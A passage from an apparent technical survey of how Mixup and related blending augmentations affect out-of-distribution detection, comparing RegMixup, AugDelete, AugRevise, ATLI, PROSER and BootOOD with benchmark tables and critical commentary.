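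Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, also found a positive correlation across 525 published classifiers. They built a test for each model from ImageNet-21k, which includes thousands of classes missing from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. They sorted these classes by the model's confidence on them and divided them into eleven groups of increasing difficulty. They used MSP for the main comparison.

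Three differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement. One is how the models became more accurate. Vaze and colleagues, and Galil and colleagues, compared many architectures, whereas Krumpl and colleagues changed only the training. For example, torchvision's RegNet with v1 weights and ResNet-50 with v2 weights have nearly the same accuracy (80.4% and 80.9%), but their average AUROCs with the maximum logit are 83.4% and 72.8%. RegNet reached that accuracy through a better architecture, and ResNet-50 through a more elaborate training recipe.

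The age of the models also matters. Galil and colleagues took theirs from torchvision 0.10 and an early version of timm, before torchvision released its v2 weights.

The size of the loss also depends on the detection score. On the v2 ResNet-50, MSP loses 3.6 points and energy loses 30, so a survey that relies on MSP would miss most of the damage. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found a pronounced decline at high accuracy for ReAct but a negligible one for GEN.

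In earlier work, Vaze and colleagues raised the AUROC of MSP on Tiny ImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7% by training longer and adding stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which softens the training labels. The starting point was close to chance, and the result does not show how much label smoothing contributed.

### The limits of bundled recipes

A drop in detection performance between two published models cannot be attributed to Mixup alone, because the v2 recipe changes about a dozen things. The ImageNet200 runs that each test a single change suggest that CutMix and label smoothing do more harm than Mixup at α = 0.2. In the same runs, longer training, the new weight decay and averaged weights did not lower the maximum logit's average AUROC.

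With another recipe, a network trained on mixed images can still work well with logit scores. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) describes a training procedure for the timm library that uses both Mixup and CutMix but replaces the usual loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. A blend of 70% bird and 30% truck is then labeled as fully a bird and fully a truck, rather than having its label divided between the two.

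Xiong and colleagues tested A1, a ResNet-50 from this family. Its accuracy in the survey by Krumpl and colleagues is 80.1%, close to that of torchvision v2.

| Score | Torchvision v1 | Torchvision v2 | timm A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | 84.07% |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 82.43% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | 81.81% |
| ViM | 82.38% | 57.01% | 81.66% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 82.95% |

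The energy score loses less than a point with A1, compared with 30 points with v2. The loss function is a plausible reason, because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't constrain that level, since it depends only on the softmax probabilities, whereas binary cross-entropy fixes it by pushing down the logit of each absent class separately.

The two recipes differ in other ways too, and small changes within the timm family also affect detection. A variant called A1h is within 0.01 points of A1 in accuracy, but Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 75.7% for A1h and 84.7% for A1.

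## Tests of three repairs: RegMixup, AugDelete and AugRevise

Three methods try to undo the damage that training on blends may do to detection. RegMixup, from Pinto and colleagues, adds unmixed images to the training. AugDelete, from Xiong and colleagues, retrains only the last layer of a finished network, without Mixup or label smoothing. AugRevise, from the same team, keeps the blends but adds a loss that pushes their scores below those of clean images. All three beat ordinary Mixup, at least with scores that use the logits. Their advantage over plain training is smaller, and for RegMixup and AugDelete it disappears on some datasets.

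### RegMixup's loss

RegMixup adds two cross-entropy losses, one for a clean image x₁ with its one-hot label y₁ and one for a blend x with its divided label y:

L = CE(p(x₁), y₁) + η · CE(p(x), y)

The weight η sets how much the blends count. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one value of λ from Beta(α, α) for the whole batch.
2. Pair every image with another image from the same batch, and blend the two images and their labels.
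3. Compute the average cross-entropy on the clean batch and on the blended batch.
4. Add the two, with η as the weight on the second, and update the network.

Suppose the network gives a clean bird a probability of 0.9 for "bird". The first loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. Suppose also that, for an even blend of a bird and a truck, it gives 0.6 to "bird" and 0.3 to "truck". The second loss is then 0.86. Its minimum is 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5. With η = 1, the value Pinto and colleagues used, the total loss is 0.97.

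They tuned α for accuracy, as they had for ordinary Mixup. RegMixup did best at α = 20 on CIFAR-10 and α = 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while ordinary Mixup did best at 0.3 or less. At α = 20, about four fifths of the draws of λ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so most blends are close to even.

The difference arises because RegMixup also trains on clean images. Ordinary Mixup trains the network only on blends, so they have to stay close to the unmixed photographs it will process in use. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary Mixup, raising α from 0.3 to 10 cut held-out accuracy from 80.3% to 75.8%. With RegMixup, the same change raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.7%. The clean half of RegMixup's loss already trains the network on ordinary photographs, so a lightly mixed image, which is almost a copy of one, probably adds little.

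A large α also makes most blends nearly even, so their labels split the probability almost equally between two classes. The second loss therefore trains the network to be unsure about images that look like neither class. Pinto and colleagues describe this as a soft proxy for maximising entropy over only the two classes in the blend.

### The entropy barrier

To check this, Pinto and colleagues repeated their entropy experiment on CIFAR-10 blends with a RegMixup network, and drew a heat map of entropy against λ for each kind of training. Plain training had kept entropy low at every λ, and ordinary Mixup had raised it at almost every λ. The RegMixup network had very low entropy when λ was close to 0 or 1 and high entropy everywhere in between. They call this an entropy barrier.

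The fitted temperatures agree with the heat map. Mixup had made the CIFAR-10 networks underconfident, with temperatures of 0.73 and 0.82. RegMixup left them slightly overconfident, at 1.12 and 1.31, as networks with standard training are. RegMixup therefore removes the high entropy on familiar images that Pinto and colleagues blamed for Mixup's poor detection.

However, the barrier in the heat map lies between pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and an unfamiliar photograph may not fall there. Only a test on OOD images can show whether the barrier helps detection.

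### RegMixup against plain training and Mixup

Each table cell gives RegMixup's AUROC, followed in brackets by its changes, in points, from plain training and from ordinary Mixup.

| Training set | OOD set | WideResNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.63% (+1.0, +6.5) | 89.63% (+1.0, +5.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 96.72% (+0.7, +9.2) | 95.39% (+2.2, +6.0) |
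| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.19% (+3.8, +6.2) | 90.04% (+2.2, +5.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.27% (+0.2, +2.9) | 79.44% (+0.1, +2.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.32% (+9.6, +10.6) | 88.66% (+6.2, +11.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.13% (+2.1, +2.5) | 82.56% (+2.7, +2.4) |

RegMixup beat plain training in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points, and beat ordinary Mixup by an average of 5.9 points. Half of the total gain over plain training comes from one pairing, CIFAR-100 networks tested on images of house numbers. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which closely resembles CIFAR-100, RegMixup and plain training scored almost the same.

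(In the first row, the two architectures have identical results to two decimals, both for RegMixup and for plain training. That may be a coincidence, but a copying error is possible.)

The comparison with plain training is probably fair in its choice of score, because Pinto and colleagues seem to have used the Dempster-Shafer score for both.

On ImageNet-O, RegMixup reached 57.05%, compared with 55.97% for plain training and 55.54% for Mixup. All three are close to chance. Accuracy rose everywhere, for example from 76.60% to 77.68% on ImageNet.

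In OOD detection on the CIFAR sets, an ensemble of networks had a higher AUROC than RegMixup in eight of the twelve comparisons, although Pinto and colleagues write in their introduction that RegMixup outperforms the ensemble in most cases. However, RegMixup takes only about 1.5 times as long to train as a plain network, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary Mixup and five times for the ensemble, and it needs no more compute than a plain network at test time.

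### The same repair applied to CutMix

If networks detect badly because they never see clean images, adding clean images should also help CutMix. Pinto and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment by replacing Mixup with CutMix in the RegMixup loss. AUROC was higher than with ordinary CutMix in four of twelve comparisons and lower in the other eight, with an average drop of half a point over all twelve. The largest drop was 4.9 points, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers. RegMixup itself beat this CutMix version in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

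They also added the clean loss to training that used either Mixup or CutMix, chosen at random. AUROC rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. On one OOD set, house numbers, the change ranged from a gain of 10.7 points (WideResNet, CIFAR-10) to a loss of 6.2 (ResNet-50, CIFAR-10).

The missing clean images therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for CutMix. A CutMix picture consists of unaltered pieces of two photographs, so the clean loss and the blended loss may push the model toward conflicting predictions from the same local details. This is a guess that nobody has tested here.

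### Re-tests by other teams

Two other teams have compared RegMixup with plain training on the OpenOOD benchmark. Xiong and colleagues trained their own RegMixup networks and scored them by the maximum logit. Zhang and colleagues, who built version 1.5 of the benchmark, included RegMixup among the augmentations they tested. Xiong and colleagues also list MSP results for RegMixup on the CIFAR sets. These results appear to come from the benchmark, because neighbouring entries match its published figures. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, from plain training.

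| Networks | Training set | Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Maximum logit | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-10 | MSP | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-100 | MSP | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | ImageNet200 | Maximum logit | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet200 | MSP | +0.8 | +0.7 |
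| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet200 | ASH | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet | MSP | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet | ReAct | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet | ASH | +0.3 | −0.4 |

These results confirm that RegMixup avoids most of the harm that Mixup does, but its gains over plain training are mostly one or two points. On ImageNet200 with the maximum logit, RegMixup averages 86.97%, no better than the 87.00% for plain training, though it is 0.3 points ahead of the plain networks that Xiong and colleagues trained themselves. ReAct and ASH, which alter the feature activations, improve least or get worse. Both were designed on plainly trained networks, and RegMixup presumably still changes the activations enough to affect how well they work.

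In the survey by Krumpl and colleagues, the RegMixup model was slightly worse on average than a plain network and clearly better than the Mixup model. The RegMixup model's accuracy, 76.7%, matches that of the network in OpenOOD v1.5, so the two are probably the same network rather than separate training runs. This accuracy is one percentage point lower than that of the ImageNet network that Pinto and colleagues trained.

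*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its measure covers misclassified images and OOD inputs together, so the figures are not AUROCs. On CIFAR-100, RegMixup scored higher than plain training with all nine detection scores when the OOD images were near, but lower with eight of the nine when they were far. With MSP, for example, the near figure rose from 67.4 to 68.8 and the far figure fell from 57.0 to 55.1. RegMixup also raised accuracy by two points, so some of the improvement on near sets could come from fewer errors on familiar images. Ordinary Mixup beat plain training with MSP on both near and far sets under this measure, so whether Mixup appears to help depends heavily on the measure used.

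The choice of α had a surprisingly large effect in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues:

| α on ImageNet200 | RegMixup, average AUROC | RegMixup, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 87.6% |

At α = 0.2, RegMixup is 5.5 points worse than plain training. This is hard to understand, because most blends at that α are almost clean photographs, and a network trained on clean images and near-copies of them should behave much like one trained on clean images alone. Ordinary Mixup at the same α reached 86.5% without training on any clean images.

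CutMix may be part of the reason, because Xiong and colleagues may have used it alongside Mixup in their RegMixup networks. But even Mixup combined with CutMix, without the clean loss, scored 85.1%. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the low figures at small α are better treated as a reason to tune α than as evidence about how RegMixup works.

### AugDelete: retraining the last layer

Unlike RegMixup, which requires training a network from scratch, AugDelete starts from a trained one. It passes the training images through the network once, without the augmentations, and stores their feature vectors. It then trains only the last layer's weights wᵢ and offsets bᵢ on those vectors, with ordinary cross-entropy and one-hot labels. Xiong and colleagues do this for 15 passes through the data. Since the features stay fixed, the earlier layers, which take most of the computation, run only once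 per image. Using about 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%.

The method is also an experiment, because if detection recovers while the features stay the same, the features must still have contained the information that the logits had lost.

For torchvision's ResNet-50, much of the lost performance did come back. The AUROCs are averages over near and far sets.

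| Score | v1 | v2 | v2 after AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | 83.10% |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| ViM | 82.38% | 57.01% | 83.10% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | 81.83% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |

Detection with the energy score went from near chance to within a point of the v1 network, while accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%. KNN's results could not change, because KNN does not use the last layer. KNN had lost little before the repair, which fits the CIFAR-10 results in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, where Mixup harmed energy but not KNN.

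The repair recovers less than the maximum-logit AUROCs suggest. At the FPR95 threshold, the repaired network still accepts 63% of OOD images, against 53% for v1 and 85% for the unrepaired v2 network. Its AUROC is higher than v1's on near-OOD images (78.7% against 76.5%) but lower on far-OOD images (87.5% against 89.6%). With NNGuide, which also depends on similarity between features, the repaired network is still nine points behind v1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to features that the v2 recipe had already impaired.

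AugDelete removes the v2 recipe's Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all at once. The smaller networks separate their effects better. After training with Mixup and CutMix but no label smoothing, the maximum logit's AUROC changed as follows:

- On CIFAR-100 it had fallen from 80.4% to 75.1%, and AugDelete brought it back to 79.1%, about three quarters of the loss.
- On ImageNet200 it had fallen from 87.0% to 85.1%, and AugDelete brought it back to 85.8%, a little over a third of the loss.
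- On CIFAR-10 it had fallen from 89.3% to 86.6%, and AugDelete raised it to 91.1%, above plain training.

The CIFAR-10 figures assume that the better of two inconsistently labelled rows in the supplement belongs to Mixup. The other row ends at 91.2%, so the result is the same either way. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the statement by Xiong and colleagues that networks trained with Mixup or label smoothing remain worse than plain ones after AugDelete. Their statement is true only of the other two datasets.

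Retraining the last layer does not help every network. On networks trained without mixing, AugDelete raised the average by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 on ImageNet200. The much larger gains after mixed training therefore come mainly from undoing the effect of mixing on the last layer. Apparently no damage remains in the features on CIFAR-10, but most of it remains on ImageNet200, where the total damage was small.

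### AugDelete on other networks

Xiong and colleagues also applied AugDelete to seven other torchvision networks. The table gives the average AUROC with the maximum logit.

| Network | v1 | v2 | v2 after AugDelete | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 83.9% | 75.7% | 84.5% | −0.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | 83.9% | 67.4% | 80.3% | −0.2 |
| RegNet | 83.4% | 75.3% | 82.3% | −0.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.3% | 77.3% | 79.5% | −2.0 |
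| ConvNeXt | – | 80.5% | 84.1% | −0.6 |
| Swin-T | – | 80.2% | 86.0% | −0.3 |
| ViT | – | 75.9% | 85.9% | −0.1 |

Every network improved by 2 to 13 points. Of the four networks with a v1 version to compare, only ResNeXt-50 did better than that version. MobileNetV2 lost two points of accuracy, more than its v2 weights had gained.

Retraining the whole network instead of just the last layer did not consistently help. It raised ResNet-50's average AUROC from 83.1% to 83.7% but lowered Swin-T's from 86.0% to 82.5%, and it reduced accuracy more in both cases. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training without augmentation harms features that the augmentations had improved.

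The best results came from timm's A1, the ResNet-50 trained on blends with binary cross-entropy. AugDelete raised its AUROC from 81.8% to 89.6% with energy and from 82.4% to 88.1% with the maximum logit. These results are well above the plain v1 network's, so AugDelete did more than recover lost AUROC. It also changed the loss function from binary to ordinary cross-entropy, and A1's long training may have produced better features than either torchvision recipe. Xiong and colleagues call these results preliminary.

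### AugRevise: a loss on the scores themselves

Xiong and colleagues argue that RegMixup leaves one thing to chance. It trains on clean images and on blends, but nothing in its loss compares the scores of the two. AugRevise adds such a comparison, the virtual separation loss. Let E be the sum of the exponentiated logits, Σᵢ exp fᵢ, for a clean image or a blend, and let m be the larger of λ and 1 − λ. The loss is

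L_vs = −P_λ log P_v − (1 − P_λ) log(1 − P_v)

with

P_v = E_blend / (E_clean + E_blend)

P_λ = m / (1 + m)

L_vs is lowest when P_v equals P_λ, which happens when E_blend = m · E_clean. Taking logarithms turns this into a target for the energy scores:

S(clean) − S(blend) = −log m

For an even blend, m is 0.5 and P_λ is one third. The clean image's sum should then be twice the blend's, so its energy score should be higher by log 2, or 0.69. For a blend with λ = 0.9, the target gap is 0.11, and for an unmixed image it is zero.

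The paper describes the loss as fixing the ratio between the maximum logits, but the formula imposes a much weaker constraint. If the clean image scored 10, a fixed ratio would require an even blend to score 5, whereas the formula gives 9.31. This target gap of 0.69 is small compared with the four points of energy that separated a CIFAR-10 picture from a house number in Liu and colleagues' example. The loss penalises gaps larger than the target as well as smaller ones.

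It does, however, act on the overall level of an image's logits, which ordinary cross-entropy ignores. Shifting that level for only the clean image or only the blend changes L_vs. AugRevise thus controls the level of the clean image's logits relative to the blend's, and the energy and maximum-logit scores depend on that level.

The complete method adds L_vs to the RegMixup loss and drops label smoothing. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, then applies AugDelete to the last layer. Xiong and colleagues also tested the repaired Mixup without the other augmentations by adding it to the plain recipe. Each cell gives the average AUROC with the maximum logit, then the accuracy.

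| Training set | Plain | RegMixup | Mixup with AugRevise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3%, 95.1% | 91.2%, 96.3% | 92.4%, 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4%, 77.3% | 82.3%, 80.4% | 84.3%, 81.2% |
| ImageNet200 | 87.00%, 86.4% | 86.97%, 87.6% | 87.72%, 87.3% |

AugRevise beat plain training on all three datasets, by 3.1, 3.9 and 0.7 points. On ImageNet200 it also lowered FPR95 from 46.9% to 42.1%. It was much less sensitive to α than RegMixup, and at α = 0.2 it still reached 87.3% on ImageNet200.

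L_vs may not have produced these gains. The AugRevise algorithm ends with AugDelete, so if Xiong and colleagues followed it here, the AugRevise networks had a last layer retrained on clean images and the RegMixup networks did not. On ImageNet200, AugDelete alone improved a network trained with Mixup and CutMix by 0.7 points, about the same as AugRevise's lead over RegMixup. Testing a RegMixup network with AugDelete would have shown whether L_vs was responsible.

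The other augmentations also affect the results. The complete AugRevise recipe reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10, but TrivialAugment alone reached 93.7%. On CIFAR-100 the complete recipe scored 83.7%, slightly less than repaired Mixup without the extra augmentations. On ImageNet200 it scored 87.9%, and adding label smoothing back lowered this to 87.2%.

### AugRevise on ImageNet

A ResNet-50 trained with AugRevise on the full ImageNet for 100 passes reached 84.8% in detection with the maximum logit and 77.7% in classification accuracy. The v1 network reached 83.0% and 76.2%. The v2 network has a higher accuracy, 80.9%, after six times as much training.

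Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the v2 network with AugRevise for ten passes. They describe this as worse than training from the beginning, but the difference in average AUROC is only 0.2 points, and the fine-tuned network is two points more accurate, at 79.9%. It does worse on far-OOD images at the FPR95 threshold, accepting 42% of them, compared with 36% after full training. For a developer who already has the v2 weights, fine-tuning looks like the better choice unless that threshold matters most.

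Xiong and colleagues, who developed AugRevise, ran all of these comparisons, and their choice of competitors on ImageNet favoured it. They report 87.2% for AugRevise with NNGuide, its best result, compared with 82.1% for AugMix with MSP. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix with ASH averages 89.1% on the same OOD sets, and even a plainly trained network with ASH averages 87.0%. AugRevise's advantage on ImageNet therefore depends largely on the detection score used with each competitor. On ImageNet200, AugRevise with NNGuide still leads AugMix with ASH, by 89.3% to 88.8%.

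## Blends of training images as stand-ins for outliers

AugRevise trains a network to score blends below clean images, in the hope that it will then score unfamiliar images lower too. This can only work if blends resemble unfamiliar images in the ways that matter to a detector. If they do, blends could also replace the real outlier images used in outlier exposure, which a developer may not have.

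### How closely blends resemble unfamiliar images

Xiong and colleagues used the maximum logit to measure how closely blends resemble OOD images. They blended ID images with λ between 0 and 0.5 and calculated two AUROCs at each λ, one for telling ID images from blends and one for telling blends from OOD images. At λ = 0 the "blend" is a clean image, so the first AUROC is 50% and the second is the network's ordinary detection AUROC. As λ approached 0.5, the first rose and the second fell, so they concluded that blends can serve as virtual outliers.

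A blend can be a good substitute for an outlier under one detection score and a poor one under another, because two images with the same maximum logit can differ in their other logits. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a blend logits of 5 for "bird" and "truck" and 0 for the other eight classes, while it gives an unfamiliar photograph a logit of 5 for one class and 2 for the other nine. The maximum logit is 5 for both, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.49 for the blend and 0.69 for the photograph.

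### Using blends to set up a score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses blends to adjust a detection score to a trained network without retraining it. Large logits on the lower-ranked classes raise the energy score, lower MSP and leave the maximum logit unchanged, and which of these common scores works best depends on the network. For a ResNet-50d, FPR95 was 78% with MSP and 86% with energy, but for a MobileNetV3 it was 75% with MSP and 64% with energy.

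Their method, ATLI, uses pseudo-outliers to find out which of the lower-ranked logits help on a given network:

1. Blend pairs of training images from different classes, with λ fixed at 0.5.
2. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of all training images, and draw an equal number of artificial feature vectors from its low-density regions.
3. Compute the logits of the training images and the pseudo-outliers, and sort each input's logits by size.
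4. For each rank below the top, use the logit at that rank as a score, calculate AUROC minus FPR95, and keep the best ranks (100 of them on ImageNet).
5. Give a rank a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high on training images as on pseudo-outliers, and a minus sign otherwise.

The detection score is then

S(x) = g₁(x) + (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} sᵢ gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ is the i-th largest logit, standardised with its mean and standard deviation on the training data, M is the set of ranks kept, and sᵢ is the sign.

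Shijo and colleagues added the Gaussian samples because they thought blends stay in-distribution and leave too much of the input space uncovered. They also tested each source of pseudo-outliers separately. The figures are averages over six ImageNet networks and six OOD sets. Jigsaw images are training images with their pieces shuffled.

| Pseudo-outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum logit only) | 81.89% | 54.51% |
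| Even blends | 86.36% | 49.79% |
| Gaussian samples | 77.18% | 59.33% |
| Jigsaw images | 85.70% | 52.47% |
| Even blends and Gaussian samples | 86.86% | 47.78% |

Blends alone improved AUROC by 4.5 points and FPR95 by 4.7 points, compared with ATLI's total improvements of 5.0 and 6.7 points. Gaussian samples alone did worse than no pseudo-outliers, mainly because they failed on the ResNet-50d and the MobileNetV3.

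ATLI uses the blends only to choose ranks and their signs, so the blends don't need to closely resemble real outliers. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network gave almost the same AUROC, 86.75%. But Shijo and colleagues picked that range after seeing how each rank performed on real OOD images, and ATLI doesn't need such images.

### Blends as an "unknown" class

In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort images into K known classes and label everything else "unknown". *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) adds "unknown" to the network as class K + 1 and makes it the training target for blends. The paper's method, PROSER, blends hidden activations instead of pixels. It passes two images from different classes through the early layers, blends the results with α = 2, and passes the blend through the later layers.

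PROSER also trains the "unknown" output on clean images. For a picture of a bird, it first applies the usual loss, then removes "bird" from the outputs and trains the network to give "unknown" the highest remaining logit. The "unknown" logit should therefore be the second largest on familiar images, so it acts as a threshold that adapts to each image. (PROSER has five "unknown" outputs and uses the largest.) After training, Zhou and colleagues add a constant to this logit, chosen so that the network still accepts 95% of held-out familiar images. The score is in effect the largest known-class logit minus the "unknown" logit.

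The table gives AUROCs for telling known from unknown classes, averaged over five random choices of classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP | Best earlier method | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 house-number digits | The other 4 | 88.6% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 67.7% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | The other 180 | 57.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

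Accuracy on the known classes fell by at most 0.2 points. However, Zhou and colleagues took the MSP figures from earlier papers, which used weak networks. Vaze and colleagues later raised the same MSP baseline on Tiny ImageNet well above PROSER's result without any pseudo-outliers. Blends are also only part of PROSER. In a test on CIFAR-100, the blends and the extra training on clean images each improved recognition on their own, and using both worked best.

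Zhou and colleagues also compared hidden blends with pixel blends, using 15 known and 15 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. They measured macro F1, which balances precision and recall and averages the result over all classes, including "unknown".

| α | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel blends | 62.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Hidden blends | 63.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

They explain that pixel blends work less well because a blend of two classes can land near a third. This is manifold intrusion again, but the "unknown" label makes it more harmful. If a blend of a 1 and a 5 looks like an 8, training on PROSER's target would teach the network to reject an 8.

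### Blended sentences

A bank's dialogue system assigns each request to an intent, such as reporting a lost card, and should recognise when a request matches none of them. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) train such a system on blends. Since words can't be averaged like pixels, they blend the 768-number vectors that the language model BERT computes for two sentences with different intents. They draw the mixing weight uniformly from 0 to 1, and the target is again class K + 1. They also add real sentences from unrelated sources, such as film reviews, with the same target. The classifier picks the class with the highest output, so it needs no separate score or threshold.

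They tested this on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 intents, by training on some of the intents and treating the rest as unknown. The figures are accuracies over known and unknown requests together. The last row shows an ordinary classifier with a separate outlier detector applied to its features.

| Outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 38.8% | 57.4% |
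| Unrelated real sentences | 37.6% | 48.6% | 69.6% |
| Blends | 82.0% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Both | 88.4% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| None, with a separate detector | 76.5% | 82.5% | 86.3% |

The first row is a poor baseline because that classifier cannot label anything "unknown". Compared with the separate detector, training on blends alone scored 5.5 points higher when a quarter of the intents were known, less than a point higher when half were, and 2.1 points lower when three quarters were. Only blends combined with real sentences did better in all three cases.

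Blends still did far better than real sentences alone. This is probably because most of the unknown requests came from the same dataset as the known ones and so resembled them, and training on film reviews does little to help a classifier tell one kind of request from another.

Too many blends can lower accuracy. Zhan and colleagues trained on a set of banking requests, with 100 real requests in each batch, and accuracy dropped markedly when they raised the number of blends per batch from 400 to 5,000. They suspect that some blends fell inside known classes.

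### Different targets for the same blend

Neither PROSER nor the method of Zhan and colleagues gives blends Mixup's shared label. A further option is the uniform target of outlier exposure, which *HyperMix* (2023) describes as a common label for outliers. For an even blend of a bird and a truck, and a network with ten known classes, the targets are:

| Target | Bird | Truck | Each other known class | Unknown |
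|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (Mixup, RegMixup) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Uniform (outlier exposure) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Extra class (PROSER, Zhan and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network that fits the shared target has an MSP of 0.5 on this blend of a bird and a truck, and one that fits the uniform target has an MSP of 0.1. The uniform target separates the blend more sharply from clean images, but trains the network to ignore the visible bird and truck. With the extra class, the network can be fully confident that the blend is "unknown" without hurting detection, because the detector uses the "unknown" output directly.

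The targets differ even more on uneven blends. At λ = 0.95 the picture looks like a bird, and the shared target is 0.95 "bird", close to an ordinary label. The other two targets don't change with λ, so they train the network to reject what is almost a clean bird. This may be why PROSER did best at α = 2, where one image has a weight of at least 0.95 in 1.5% of blends, compared with 36% at α = 0.4. Zhan and colleagues argue instead that such hard examples make a classifier more discriminating, but they did not test this by varying the distribution of weights.

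Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, give the blend no class label and train the network to give it a shorter feature vector instead. They first train an ordinary classifier until the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean. Measured from the centre of all the classes, the K class means then have about the same length m and point in evenly spread directions. A blend of two means has the squared length

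m² [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · K/(K − 1)]

With ten classes, an even blend of two class means is two thirds as long as either mean, and a blend at λ = 0.9 is 89% as long. BootOOD trains blended features towards several target lengths, all shorter than the usual feature length, and applies the classification loss only to clean images.

BootOOD reached an AUROC of 92.4% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 when it used feature length as the score, compared with 90.7% for KNN on a plain network. On CIFAR-100, the same score reached only 43.1%, worse than chance. The 83.1% in the paper's main comparison comes from predictive entropy instead. The 43.1% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's plot for CIFAR-100, in which ID features are clearly longer than OOD features. Removing the losses on length lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, so the blends seem to have helped, though not in the intended way.

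### Inputs far from every known class

Blends lie between known classes, so they may teach a network little about inputs far from every known class. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) tested this objection in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. They trained networks with an extra class for pseudo-outliers and measured the area without training points where a network still predicted a known class, so a smaller area is better.

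| Pseudo-outliers | Area wrongly treated as known |
|---|---|
| None | 5.65 |
| Blends | 8.20 |
| Corrupted training points | 0.40 |
| Corrupted blends | 0.37 |

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues make stand-ins for outliers by pasting a patch of one training image into another, as CutMix does, and then adding corruptions such as noise, fog or blur. A network trained this way on CIFAR-100 detected images of house numbers as outliers with an AUROC of 99.7%. Almost all of the benefit came from the corruptions, which scatter points around each class. Using blends alone was worse than using no stand-ins.

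The experiment in the plane shows that the problem can occur, but not how serious it is for images. A detector works with features and logits, and a network may place an unfamiliar picture between two known classes even if its pixels don't resemble an average of training images. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) relies on the observation that OOD features often fall between clusters of known classes. It places pseudo-outliers between an ID feature and the closest feature of another class, to avoid outliers that are too easy to tell from ID data.

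Some results on distant inputs are encouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet and LSUN. Macro F1 was about 64 with a confidence threshold and between 82 and 87 with PROSER. For a classifier of handwritten digits, PROSER improved on the threshold by 27 points on letters from other alphabets but by only 5 on pure noise, where the threshold already did well. The extra training on clean images may account for part of these gains.

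Blends do not cover every kind of outlier. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, adding unrelated sentences to the blends raised accuracy by another 4 to 6 points. Wang and colleagues designed BootOOD for near-OOD images. They describe its gains on far-OOD images as more modest, which they attribute to most methods already doing well there.

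## Mixing training images with real outliers

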